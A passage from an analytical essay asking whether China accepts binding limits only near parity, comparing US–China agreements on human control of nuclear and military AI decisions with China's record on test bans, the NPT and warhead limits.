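China accepted only arrangements that would leave its developers about as free as before, as the parity hypothesis predicts. The same arrangements also left American developers free, and there is no sign that Washington proposed anything stricter. China had no say on the only item likely to slow it much.

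### Why the talks resumed

The gap between the two countries was smaller in 2026 than at the time of the Geneva talks, but it had probably narrowed by early 2025, and the next AI meeting came more than a year and a half later. That delay weakens the case a supporter of the parity hypothesis could argue, that China had become confident enough to talk. McGuire also writes that the Chinese government had long wanted an AI safety dialogue. If he is right, China was willing to talk even when it was far behind, and the shrinking gap was not why it entered the dialogue.

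The AI accidents of the summer came too late to have started the process, since McGuire wrote before the May summit that the two governments were reportedly considering a dialogue. The accidents may well have influenced what the governments agreed on, as Bessent concentrated on the incident channel in the September talks. They were hardly comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis, but they gave officials a concrete example of something neither government wanted to misunderstand. Worries about what new models could do to banks and computer networks had been growing since the spring and probably mattered too.

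The change in American policy explains the timing better. Trump met Xi three times between May and November 2026 and made AI part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, alongside a trade truce that they extended to January 2027. His administration also allowed some chip sales. According to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. The H200 is more powerful than the H800, which Washington had barred in 2023, so Beijing may have felt it was getting something in return.

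But Bessent also said that Chinese orders for the H200 were quite small because China was trying to develop its own chips. He had an interest in playing down the sales, but if he was right, access to American chips was a weaker incentive than one would expect for a country so short of compute. Beijing may not want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. The new limits on renting chips abroad must have strengthened that concern.

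Observers disagree about why Trump was ready to talk. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington wanted a dialogue because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Chan instead thinks Trump feels freer to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Both explanations link the AI race to America's choice to talk, whereas the parity hypothesis is about China's choice.

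## Human control of nuclear weapons and of other military decisions

The most specific AI rule that Chinese and American leaders have agreed on is that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed to it in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Two years later, according to Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi reached a similar understanding about major military actions in general. Neither rule would directly slow China's progress in frontier AI, because both restrict one use of AI and leave developers free to build more capable models. But China also trails the United States in nuclear weapons, and the side with the smaller arsenal might have more to lose by giving up automation.

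### The wording from Lima

The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting, not a signed joint text, but the accounts nearly match on the main point. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's formal readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints beside the American one, uses "stress" in place of "affirmed" but otherwise describes this need in the same words.

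The White House added that both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's formal readout omits this and does not mention AI's risks. But a longer account by a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), includes both points, so Beijing evidently did not dispute them. China had already used the phrase "prudent and responsible" about military AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative, which suggests that the Americans accepted some Chinese wording.

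Biden and Xi's sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the leader's decision to use them, which is one step in a long process. Before that decision, satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, analysts or software judge whether an attack is real, and officers prepare options and choose targets. Afterward, a communications network carries the order to the crews. Both countries may still use AI to interpret warnings, find enemy missiles, select targets and recommend a response. The sentence does not apply to conventional weapons.

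Those omissions matter because the leader may have only minutes to decide. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and one from a nearby submarine may take much less. If software wrongly reports an attack and recommends a launch, a president who follows the advice has still formally made the decision. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment to human control and involvement in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use. "Informing" would cover at least part of the warning and analysis that the Lima sentence leaves unrestricted.

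Neither government can check whether the other complies with the Lima agreement. Satellites can't show what software does inside a command centre, as they can show how many missile silos a country has, and inspectors who could find out would learn some of a nuclear power's most closely guarded secrets. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, called the agreement a step in nuclear risk reduction, which means avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished this from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them.

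### What China gave up

China arguably gave up nothing by making the promise. The Communist Party has always kept nuclear weapons under tight central control, and as far as outsiders can tell, only the top leadership can order their use, through the Central Military Commission. For decades China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles. It has also pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so its forces were meant to survive an attack and then retaliate, which makes speed less important. Letting a machine launch by itself would take from Xi a power that the party has never trusted to its own generals. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI that power.

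On the other hand, China may have had a stronger motive than the United States to want a system that could launch nuclear weapons without human approval, because it has far fewer warheads. A country with few weapons has more reason to fear a disarming first strike, in which an enemy destroys most of its missiles on the ground and kills its leaders or cuts them off from their forces. AI could make this fear worse by helping the United States find China's mobile launchers. A system that retaliated even if the leaders were dead might convince an attacker that such a strike would fail. The United States has less need for such a system, since it has more warheads and keeps many of them on submarines at sea. If China had seriously wanted one, it would have given up more in Lima than the United States did, and its agreement would count against the parity hypothesis.

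The first case is stronger. China has other ways to protect its ability to retaliate, and has been investing in more silos, mobile launchers, submarines and better early warning. It could also authorise officers in advance to act if they lost contact with Beijing. The Soviet Union also feared a strike on its leaders, and in the 1980s it built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation. By most accounts it considered full automation but left the last step to officers in a bunker. If a government with that fear and rough nuclear parity still wanted people to make the decision, China probably did too.

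The Lima sentence might not even rule out an automatic system. If Xi switched one on during a crisis, Beijing could argue that he had already made the decision. China did give up the option of openly threatening an automatic response. Such a system deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it, and China could hardly advertise one after making this promise. This was a real but small concession, because China had never made the threat.

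The Lima agreement left China free to keep adding warheads and training larger AI models. In this respect it resembles the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not stop the Soviet Union from building up its missile force. China's acceptance is consistent with the parity hypothesis, but it is weak evidence of how China would respond to a limit on its warheads or AI models.

The meeting is better evidence of whether Beijing links agreements on AI risk to export controls. Xi complained about American export controls in Lima, and Biden defended them. According to the White House's transcript, Sullivan said the administration would keep its policy until the end of its term and urge the next one to continue it. China still agreed to the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. So Beijing did not make every agreement on AI risk conditional on looser chip controls, although it may have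 been more flexible on this subject because the promise required so little of it.

### Why China waited until 2024

China took more than two years to follow the United States, Britain and France in making this promise, which is odd if the promise required little of it. An American official had publicly invited China and Russia to make it in May 2024. Sullivan noted that the American and Chinese governments had not reached this agreement at Woodside in November 2023, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes months of reported Chinese resistance before Lima. When reporters asked Sullivan whether China's position had changed, he declined to speak for Beijing.

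The parity hypothesis does not explain the timing well. A reporter in Lima recalled that China had recently refused to sign a text from Seoul, which the reporter described as ruling out the use of AI in nuclear launches. The text came from Seoul's summit on military AI in September 2024, not its AI safety summit in May. China refused in September and agreed in November, too short a time for the gap in AI or the gap in warheads to have changed much.

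The form of the agreement probably mattered more. The three Western powers had included their promise in a longer list of practices for responsible nuclear states, and the Seoul text covered military AI in general. By endorsing either, China would have accepted a standard that others had largely written. In Lima it had to accept only one sentence, which Xi and Biden announced together. Xi told Biden at the same meeting that the two countries must treat each other as equals.

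China may also have been reluctant to help Washington look responsible when Washington was conceding little. When other governments ask China for nuclear restraint, it usually answers that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut them first and that all nuclear powers should promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A pledge about AI neither reduces arsenals nor rules out first use.

Political timing is another possible explanation. Trump had won the American election eleven days before, and this was Biden's last meeting with Xi as president. Chinese officials wanted a smooth transition and had reason to end with something positive. Both governments also described the nuclear sentence as building on their earlier AI dialogue, so the Geneva talks of May 2024 may have helped lead to it even though they produced no agreement. Without a record of the negotiations, we can't tell which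 of these reasons mattered most.

Biden's adviser Sullivan said he had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward. In September 2026, when Trump and Xi were about to meet in Washington, The Standard's *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (2026) still described the United States and China as divided over how to control AI in military systems, including nuclear weapons.

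### Autonomous weapons and the military AI summits

China's best-known position on military AI dates from April 2018, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The Chinese delegation supported a treaty banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but said the ban should not cover their development. The United States opposed any new treaty, so China was asking for more restraint than the leading power was.

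But China defined these weapons very narrowly. Its position paper for the meeting defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, works without human intervention or control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can teach itself to do things people had not expected. Few generals would want such a weapon, and a drone that its operator could call back would fall outside the definition.

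The distinction between use and development suits a trailing power, which can keep working on the technology while asking others not to use theirs. A strict rule on use might also help the side with the weaker AI, because an opponent with faster and more accurate systems would lose part of its advantage if it had to wait for human approval. The parity hypothesis therefore predicts that China would support limits on use and resist limits on development, as it did in 2018. However, a leading power that distrusted its rivals would also have reason to continue its research.

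Chinese officials have since used stronger language. In May 2026 Meng Xiangqing led China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference in Singapore. Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons* reports that he opposed both developing and using lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control. As a formal policy, this would end the distinction China drew in 2018 between development and use. But Meng was answering questions at a side session, and he apparently did not explain what counts as a lack of human control. If China still defines it as narrowly as in 2018, a ban on development would restrict China little more than a ban on use. Meng also supported a legally binding agreement "when conditions are mature", which sets no deadline.

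Three summits on responsible military AI show more clearly what China has accepted, because each produced a legally non-binding text that governments could endorse or refuse.

China and the United States were among about 60 countries that supported a general call for responsible use of military AI at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, about as many governments endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", including the United States. China attended but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed a declaration on testing, clear chains of command and human responsibility for AI weapons, and neither China nor the United States did so.

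China thus accepted the most general of the three texts and neither of the more specific ones, much as it had signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the ministers' statement at the AI safety summit in Seoul. If a smaller gap in AI made China readier to accept limits, it should have been more willing to endorse a text in 2026 than in 2023, but it was less willing. This is only weak evidence against the parity hypothesis, since the A Coruña text was more demanding and China would have been accepting principles that the United States had refused. The US position changed with its president, as it had at the Paris summit. The United States endorsed the first two texts under Biden and refused the third under Trump.

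It is also unclear whether China regards itself as behind in autonomous weapons. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones, so the armed forces have a large industry to draw on. But the military seems to want American chips. The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight* reports that at least seven university laboratories supporting the armed forces have tried to obtain advanced chips from Nvidia. China might therefore be ahead in producing cheap drones but behind in the models that could direct them, and a limit on autonomy would affect both.

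Chinese officials do complain about the American lead when they discuss military AI. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, responded to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI. According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, he opposed using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance" and said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. He also warned against letting AI "excessively" affect decisions in war, wording that would still allow it considerable influence. In September the defence minister, Dong Jun, asked governments at a forum in Beijing to hold security dialogues on AI and establish rules, but he did not propose a particular limit.

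### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the main achievements of the trip.

Bessent described the agreement in several ways that are not equivalent. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using Trump's term for AI. He adds that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he says only that the two countries want a person to take part in launching any major operation.

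Taken literally, the first version would be a severe limit. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor might react too slowly, and it is hard to believe that either navy has agreed to give this up. The last version would change almost nothing, because people already take part in launching any major operation. All three versions are also weaker than the Lima sentence in one respect, because Biden and Xi spoke of human control over a decision, while Bessent spoke of human involvement, which might only mean approving what a machine has proposed.

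Chinese accounts of the meeting do not mention military decisions. Global Times and Reuters' summary of Xinhua's report, published in The Straits Times as *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), contain only Xi's general call for human control of AI. Xi was making a recommendation, not announcing an agreement. He had made the same call at the White House in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump hails Xi meet as ‘very productive’*.

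China's armed forces could have confirmed Bessent's account a week later, at a press conference on 26 November. A journalist mentioned the Shenzhen meeting and asked whether China would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary. According to the Ministry of National Defense's official transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), the spokesman answered that the two militaries talk regularly and that China is ready to carry out what the leaders agreed. He did not mention AI in that answer, but the journalist had not asked about it. American and Chinese officers had also met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea. The spokesman's summary of their talks covers encounters between ships and aircraft but not autonomous systems.

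A third text from Shenzhen, the declaration that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued on the day of the meeting, also leaves out AI. As Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) summarises it, the leaders restated the principle that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one, and they planned a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not repeat the Lima sentence, although they could easily have done so and brought Russia into it.

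We should treat the Shenzhen understanding as an American claim that China has neither confirmed nor denied. In Lima, the two governments published almost identical words, which suggests that their officials had negotiated the sentence beforehand. Nothing comparable from the Chinese side seems to have followed Shenzhen by the end of November. This silence does not prove that Bessent invented the agreement, because the formal Chinese readout after Lima also left out the sentence on military AI, which the ministry's spokesperson confirmed separately. Xi may have accepted Bessent's point in conversation without wanting to publish it, or he may have repeated his usual formula about human control and the Americans took it as a promise about military operations.

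### Whether nuclear launch is still the only exception

Before Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing, McGuire had called nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because he thought there was no other military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. He also doubted that the Lima agreement could serve as a model for harder agreements, which would constrain China's development of AI. If Trump and Xi did agree to keep AI from acting alone in all major military actions, McGuire would seem to have been wrong, within months, that nuclear weapons were the only such case.

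But the agreement contradicts McGuire only if it makes the two armed forces give something up, and on the more plausible reading it does not. Commanders could still use AI to find targets, plan an attack and direct drones once the operation had begun. The two governments' earlier positions were at least as strict. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required weapons to allow people to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and in March Jiang had asked for human control of all relevant weapon systems.

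American leaders did not suggest they were giving anything up. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. On the day of his interview, Trump said the two countries could create safeguards together but also that "whoever wins SI wins", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports.

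McGuire's claim needs qualifying, because Biden and Xi kept AI out of only one nuclear decision, and probably one that neither had wanted to automate. They did not limit its use in warning, targeting or advice.

A better test would be a rule for an activity in which automation brings a clear military advantage, such as defence against large numbers of drones, or cyberattacks, where software can find and exploit a weakness faster than a person can approve each step. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human participation is enough. If they included cyberattacks and required a person to approve each one, their forces would lose speed, and McGuire would have been too pessimistic.

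Such a rule might even suit China while American AI is better, because it would slow the more capable attacker more. But each government would want proof that the other's software waited for approval, and neither has explained how it could get that proof without exposing its own systems.

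## China's nuclear arms control record while behind in warheads

China's nuclear record is a better test of the parity hypothesis than its AI diplomacy, because other governments have asked China to accept real nuclear limits since 1963, and it has had fewer warheads than Washington and Moscow the whole time.

China still has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. A November 2026 count by the Council on Foreign Relations, cited in *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* on the Polish defence website Portal Obronny, gives China about 600 warheads, the United States 3,700 and Russia 4,400. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the Chinese stockpile has grown by about 100 warheads a year since 2023, according to NDTV's *US Accuses China Of Conducting 'Secret Nuclear Tests'*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* puts the expected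 total at 1,000 by 2030. At 100 warheads a year, China would need about three decades to match the present American stockpile.

For most of the nuclear age, however, China kept a few hundred warheads at most while the superpowers built tens of thousands. Its leaders thought that being able to retaliate was enough, so they did not try to match anyone's numbers. The parity hypothesis therefore applies best to the years before China's first test and to the build-up that began around 2020.

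### The test ban of 1963

When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty in July 1963, China was little more than a year from testing its first bomb. The Soviet Union had promised to help China build one but withdrew its help in 1959. On 31 July 1963 the Chinese government denounced the treaty as a fraud that would consolidate the three powers' nuclear monopoly.

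The treaty would have hindered China's programme. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 on a tower in the Xinjiang desert, a type of test the treaty banned. The treaty allowed underground tests, but these are harder for a beginner to prepare and measure, and China didn't attempt one until 1969. The Soviet Union could continue testing underground, so it lost much less by signing. Beijing also had good reason for its suspicion, because John F. Kennedy hoped that a test ban would hold China back and had his negotiator in Moscow sound out Nikita Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese programme.

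China's refusal to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the clearest support for the parity hypothesis in its record, because its test programme provides evidence, separate from the refusal, that the treaty would have slowed China's progress. France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960 and was also behind, refused to sign too. But China had another motive. Its quarrel with the Soviet Union was becoming an open break in July 1963, as the treaty was being negotiated, and it would have been reluctant to endorse anything Khrushchev had agreed with the Americans.

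Like Stalin in 1946, the Chinese government responded with a far more ambitious proposal, a world conference to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders have repeated the idea ever since, and in November 2026 Xi said that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time", according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). China can support abolition without giving anything up as long as no other country is about to disarm.

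### Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 for more than two decades and called it discriminatory. The treaty allows nuclear weapons only to states that had tested one before 1967 and requires all other members to renounce them. China was one of the five states this rule favoured, and it joined in March 1992.

Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not slow China's own weapons programme. The five recognised nuclear powers promise not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, but the treaty does not cap their arsenals or give inspectors the right to visit their weapons plants. China did accept a restriction on its nuclear exports, which mattered because it had helped Pakistan's nuclear programme, but it was not trying to catch up with other powers in exports.

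The timing of China's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had more to do with its standing abroad. France decided in 1991 to join, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty, and Beijing was still trying to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The treaty also barred new nuclear powers while recognising China as an existing one, so its accession is compatible with the parity hypothesis but adds little support to it.

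### Why China stopped testing in 1996

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is much harder to explain. It bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests the 1963 treaty allowed. On 29 July 1996, the day of its last acknowledged test, China announced a testing moratorium starting the next day, according to a thirtieth-anniversary report by China Radio International's Hindi service. China signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

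When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests, against 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. A weapons laboratory that can't test has to rely on old data and computer simulation, and the Americans had far more of both. By signing, China accepted that it would probably stay behind in warhead design, much the same inequality it had denounced in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

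China stopped its acknowledged tests, which is what counts under the definition of a binding limit, regardless of the treaty's legal force. One can argue that China gave up less than this suggests because that legal force is limited. China has never ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States. The treaty also can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, including India, which had already said it would not sign.

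The most common explanation is that China had finished the tests it needed most. It carried out seven between October 1993 and July 1996, while the United States, Russia and Britain were observing moratoriums, and foreign analysts think it used them to develop smaller warheads for new mobile missiles. In June 1996 it announced that it would test once more and then stop, so it did not let the negotiations interrupt its programme. This explains the timing of the decision better than the decision itself, because weapons designers can nearly always find a use for another test, and a government that put catching up first could have asked for five more years of testing.

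Concern for its reputation helps explain why China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, in *Social States* (2008), treats the signature as a leading example of China limiting its own power for the sake of its image. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with only India, Bhutan and Libya against. Many supporters were developing countries, which Beijing claimed to speak for and whose good opinion it valued. Material pressure was weaker. Japan froze most of its grants to China in 1995 over the nuclear tests but kept its much larger loans in place.

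China also benefited from the ban, because it stopped the United States from testing new designs too. China only wanted to be able to retaliate, so limiting improvements in the weapons that threatened its small force may have mattered more to it than closing the gap in test data.

During the negotiations China fought hard to limit inspections. It objected to using intelligence from spies and satellites to justify them and wanted each one to require approval by two-thirds of the treaty's executive council, but eventually accepted 30 votes out of 51. Given Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off, we would expect this from a state with a small force to hide, whatever it thought about parity.

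The United States now disputes whether China kept its promise. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020, NDTV reports. The organisation that monitors the test ban detected two very small seismic events in China that day but could not establish their cause with confidence, according to a question in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026). Mao called the American accusation "entirely groundless". McGuire more broadly describes China's record of keeping its arms control commitments as poor. If the American claim is true, China gave up less than it said in 1996, though its scientists would still learn less from small secret explosions than from open testing.

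China still defends the ban on nuclear testing. In October 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee that governments must honour their testing moratoriums, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). Trump had ordered a resumption of American testing a year earlier, although he had not followed through by February 2026. If the United States, Russia and China all tested again, China would probably learn the most, because it has the least data, so a government that cared only about catching up might have welcomed Trump's order as an excuse to resume testing.

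On balance, China's 1996 decision to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty counts against the claim that a state must reach parity before it accepts a binding limit. China was far behind in warheads and test data. It signed because its warhead designs were good enough for its purposes and refusing would have been embarrassing.

### The larger arsenals first

China's main condition for limiting its warheads long predates its present build-up. In 1982 it told the United Nations that it would join nuclear disarmament once the two superpowers had stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and had cut their arsenals by half. Both have since cut their stockpiles by more than four fifths, though they are still modernising the weapons they have left. China no longer names a figure. In October 2026 Li asked for "drastic and substantive reductions" by the state with the largest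 arsenal, meaning the United States.

The first Trump administration tried to bring China into its talks with Russia. In July 2020 Fu Cong, who headed arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said China would be happy to take part if the United States came down to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. This is the closest a Chinese official has come to stating the parity hypothesis, although Fu wanted to reach parity through American cuts rather than Chinese growth.

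China has also refused limits on weapons in which it was ahead. When the treaty on intermediate-range missiles was collapsing in 2019, Germany urged China to join a successor, and China declined. China had the world's largest land-based force of these missiles, while the treaty had left the United States with none. The parity hypothesis doesn't cover this refusal, since a leading power has its own reasons to keep its lead, but the refusal suggests that being behind is only part of why China dislikes numerical limits.

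Bilateral talks with Washington have not gone much further. The two governments held arms control consultations in November 2023, where the Americans pressed for more openness about Chinese forces and for steps to reduce nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that the consultations made little progress. China suspended them in July 2024, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan.

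The suspension was linkage, like Kosygin's use of Vietnam in 1967, and it is equally hard to tell whether the grievance was the reason or an excuse. Beijing cares a great deal about Taiwan, but in October 2024 the Biden administration approved another arms package for the island, worth about $2 billion, and three weeks later Xi agreed to the Lima sentence on human control. He evidently did not let Taiwan prevent a nuclear agreement that required no information about Chinese forces. As far as we know, the Americans had not proposed a cap in the consultations, so the suspension is better evidence of China's attitude to openness than of its attitude to limits.

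In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the country's first white paper on arms control in twenty years. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks it may disappoint readers who hoped to learn more about the arsenal. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that the white paper accepts the need to reduce nuclear risks, but proposes doing so by having all five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China already makes that promise, so it would give up nothing new, while the United States would have to stop threatening nuclear use in defence of its allies. One chapter of the white paper is about "leading" security governance in emerging fields, a role that China does not claim in cutting warheads.

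### Three-way talks after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but Trump did not accept and called for a new treaty. His administration wanted China to join the talks, but the Chinese ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, replied that China would not take part in disarmament negotiations "at this stage".

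American officials nevertheless held preparatory meetings with both Russia and China in Washington that month and then arranged separate sessions with each in Geneva, according to TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva*. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026) reports that the White House again called for three-way negotiations on 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington. Three weeks later Mao Ning said that China's forces were in a different class from American and Russian forces and that asking China to join at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. She had said nearly the same in November 2025, as CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Nuclear Arms Talk* (2025) shows.

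A month after Mao's refusal, Xi, Trump and Putin agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi did not repeat the demand that America and Russia make deep cuts first. That may mean China's position is shifting, or Xi may only have been polite as the host. The declaration contains no steps towards limits.

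In an interview that morning, Trump said the Chinese would agree to stop building weapons if the United States cut 2,000 of its own, which he called a hard thing to do. Such a cut would leave about 1,700 American warheads, still nearly three times China's 600. If a Chinese official really made this offer, it would be strong evidence against the parity hypothesis, because it would mean China would accept a freeze well short of parity in exchange for a large enough concession. But Trump was paraphrasing, and he may have invented the number to illustrate China's usual position.

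China is not the only obstacle. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to speak of a formal dialogue, whether with Washington alone or with Washington and Beijing, according to Kommersant. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), director Daryl Kimball writes that no negotiations were under way in any format and blames Trump for letting New START lapse without trying to replace it.

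### Which limits would slow China's build-up?

China's refusal to join three-way talks supports the parity hypothesis less strongly than it appears to. Beijing gives its smaller arsenal as the reason, which fits the hypothesis, but the limit it would have faced makes the refusal weaker evidence.

Kimball wants all five recognised nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces. A freeze would stop China's rapid buildup at roughly a sixth of the American stockpile, so the parity hypothesis predicts that China would refuse.

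A common ceiling at the old New START level would probably not constrain China for years. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar cited by the European Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is unlikely to exceed the treaty's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it fills every launcher it has. If China added 100 warheads a year and deployed all of them, it would reach the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads in about 2036. In the meantime, the ceiling would stop the United States from expanding its deployed arsenal. A government that wanted to catch up should find this attractive, but China has shown no interest in discussing it.

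One good explanation for that is that Washington has not publicly offered China such a ceiling, so Beijing has not had to refuse one. Another is that a ceiling would need inspections and data exchanges, which are riskier for the smaller force. Portal Obronny argues that China depends on secrecy because its weapons must survive a first strike, and that any verifiable agreement would give an enemy information for targeting them. This argument is stronger for mobile launchers than for silos, because satellites can already see silos, though not which ones contain missiles.

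China's approach to launch warnings also suggests that fear of falling behind does not fully explain its resistance to arms control. It has an agreement with Russia to give notice of certain missile launches, and it voluntarily warned the United States and others before two test flights into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Yet it has rejected calls for new notification agreements, even though giving notice would not require it to give up any warheads. Beijing seems to dislike the obligation itself, or the precedent it would set for further American requests.

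### What Chinese strategists learned from the Soviet Union

McGuire, the State Department's lead expert on US–Russia arms control in Trump's first term, offers a historical reason for China's reluctance. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists, whom he does not name, have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. According to him, they have also claimed that Soviet concessions to the United States weakened Moscow's position and contributed to its decline.

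The first half of his summary is consistent with how Chinese officials have talked since 1963. But the word "struggle" is weak evidence, because the Communist Party uses it for almost any contest, including campaigns against corruption and poverty. The second half also has some basis in history. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the Soviet Union collapsed four years after signing it. A Chinese officer could easily see a connection. But Moscow gave up more missiles because it had more, and China benefited too, since many of those missiles could have reached it.

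But Chinese writers have also drawn a nearly opposite lesson. *China's Communist Party* (2008), by the political scientist David Shambaugh, surveys Chinese studies of the Soviet collapse, which list an arms race that drained the economy among the causes. Chinese diplomats still draw on this idea, and Shen said in Geneva in February 2026 that China would not "engage in any nuclear arms race, with any country". Anyone who thinks an arms race helped bring down the Soviet Union has a reason to accept limits that would make racing unnecessary. Xi has put more weight on ideology, telling officials in 2012 that Soviet communists had lost their convictions and their control of the army.

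In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the build-up stems less from a clear military plan than from a belief that a larger arsenal will make Washington respect China and accept its rise. If he is right, parity would not necessarily lead to negotiations, because Chinese leaders want the weapons for their political effect. They might also feel secure enough to negotiate before reaching parity if Washington began to treat China as they wished.

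McGuire's summary therefore seems to describe one line of Chinese military thought fairly. It explains national policy much less convincingly, because China signed the test ban only five years after the Soviet collapse, when the supposed lesson was fresh.

### How far the record carries over to AI

China's position in AI today is closer to its nuclear position in 1963 than in 1996. It is trying to build a capability that the leader already has, and a freeze or a low cap on compute would interrupt it partway. It could also hope to catch up in AI within a few years, rather than the decades it would need in warheads, so it has more to gain from waiting before it agrees to limits.

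The conditions that allowed China to sign the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 are mostly missing for AI. China could stop testing because its warhead designs would remain useful for decades. An AI model is out of date within about a year, so Chinese leaders are unlikely to decide that they have trained enough of them. China could also be fairly sure that the United States had stopped testing, because seismic stations can detect all but very small nuclear explosions from abroad, whereas no instrument can do this for a training run.

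Reputational pressure on China would also be different in AI. In 1996 most developing countries wanted the test ban, and China would have lost standing by disappointing them. Many of the same governments now want cheap AI models and training courses, which China already offers. If they came to fear AI accidents as they had feared nuclear tests, Beijing might feel more pressure, especially to join a treaty that nearly every other country had signed.

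The nuclear record is mixed evidence for McGuire's advice to Washington. He expects that if tighter export controls produced a wide and growing American lead, China would see talks as in its interest even if they placed only modest constraints on American AI. The test ban gives this some support, because China accepted a limit that also held back a much stronger rival. But China was further behind in warheads for decades than it is ever likely to be in AI, and it never sought to negotiate a cap on its own arsenal.

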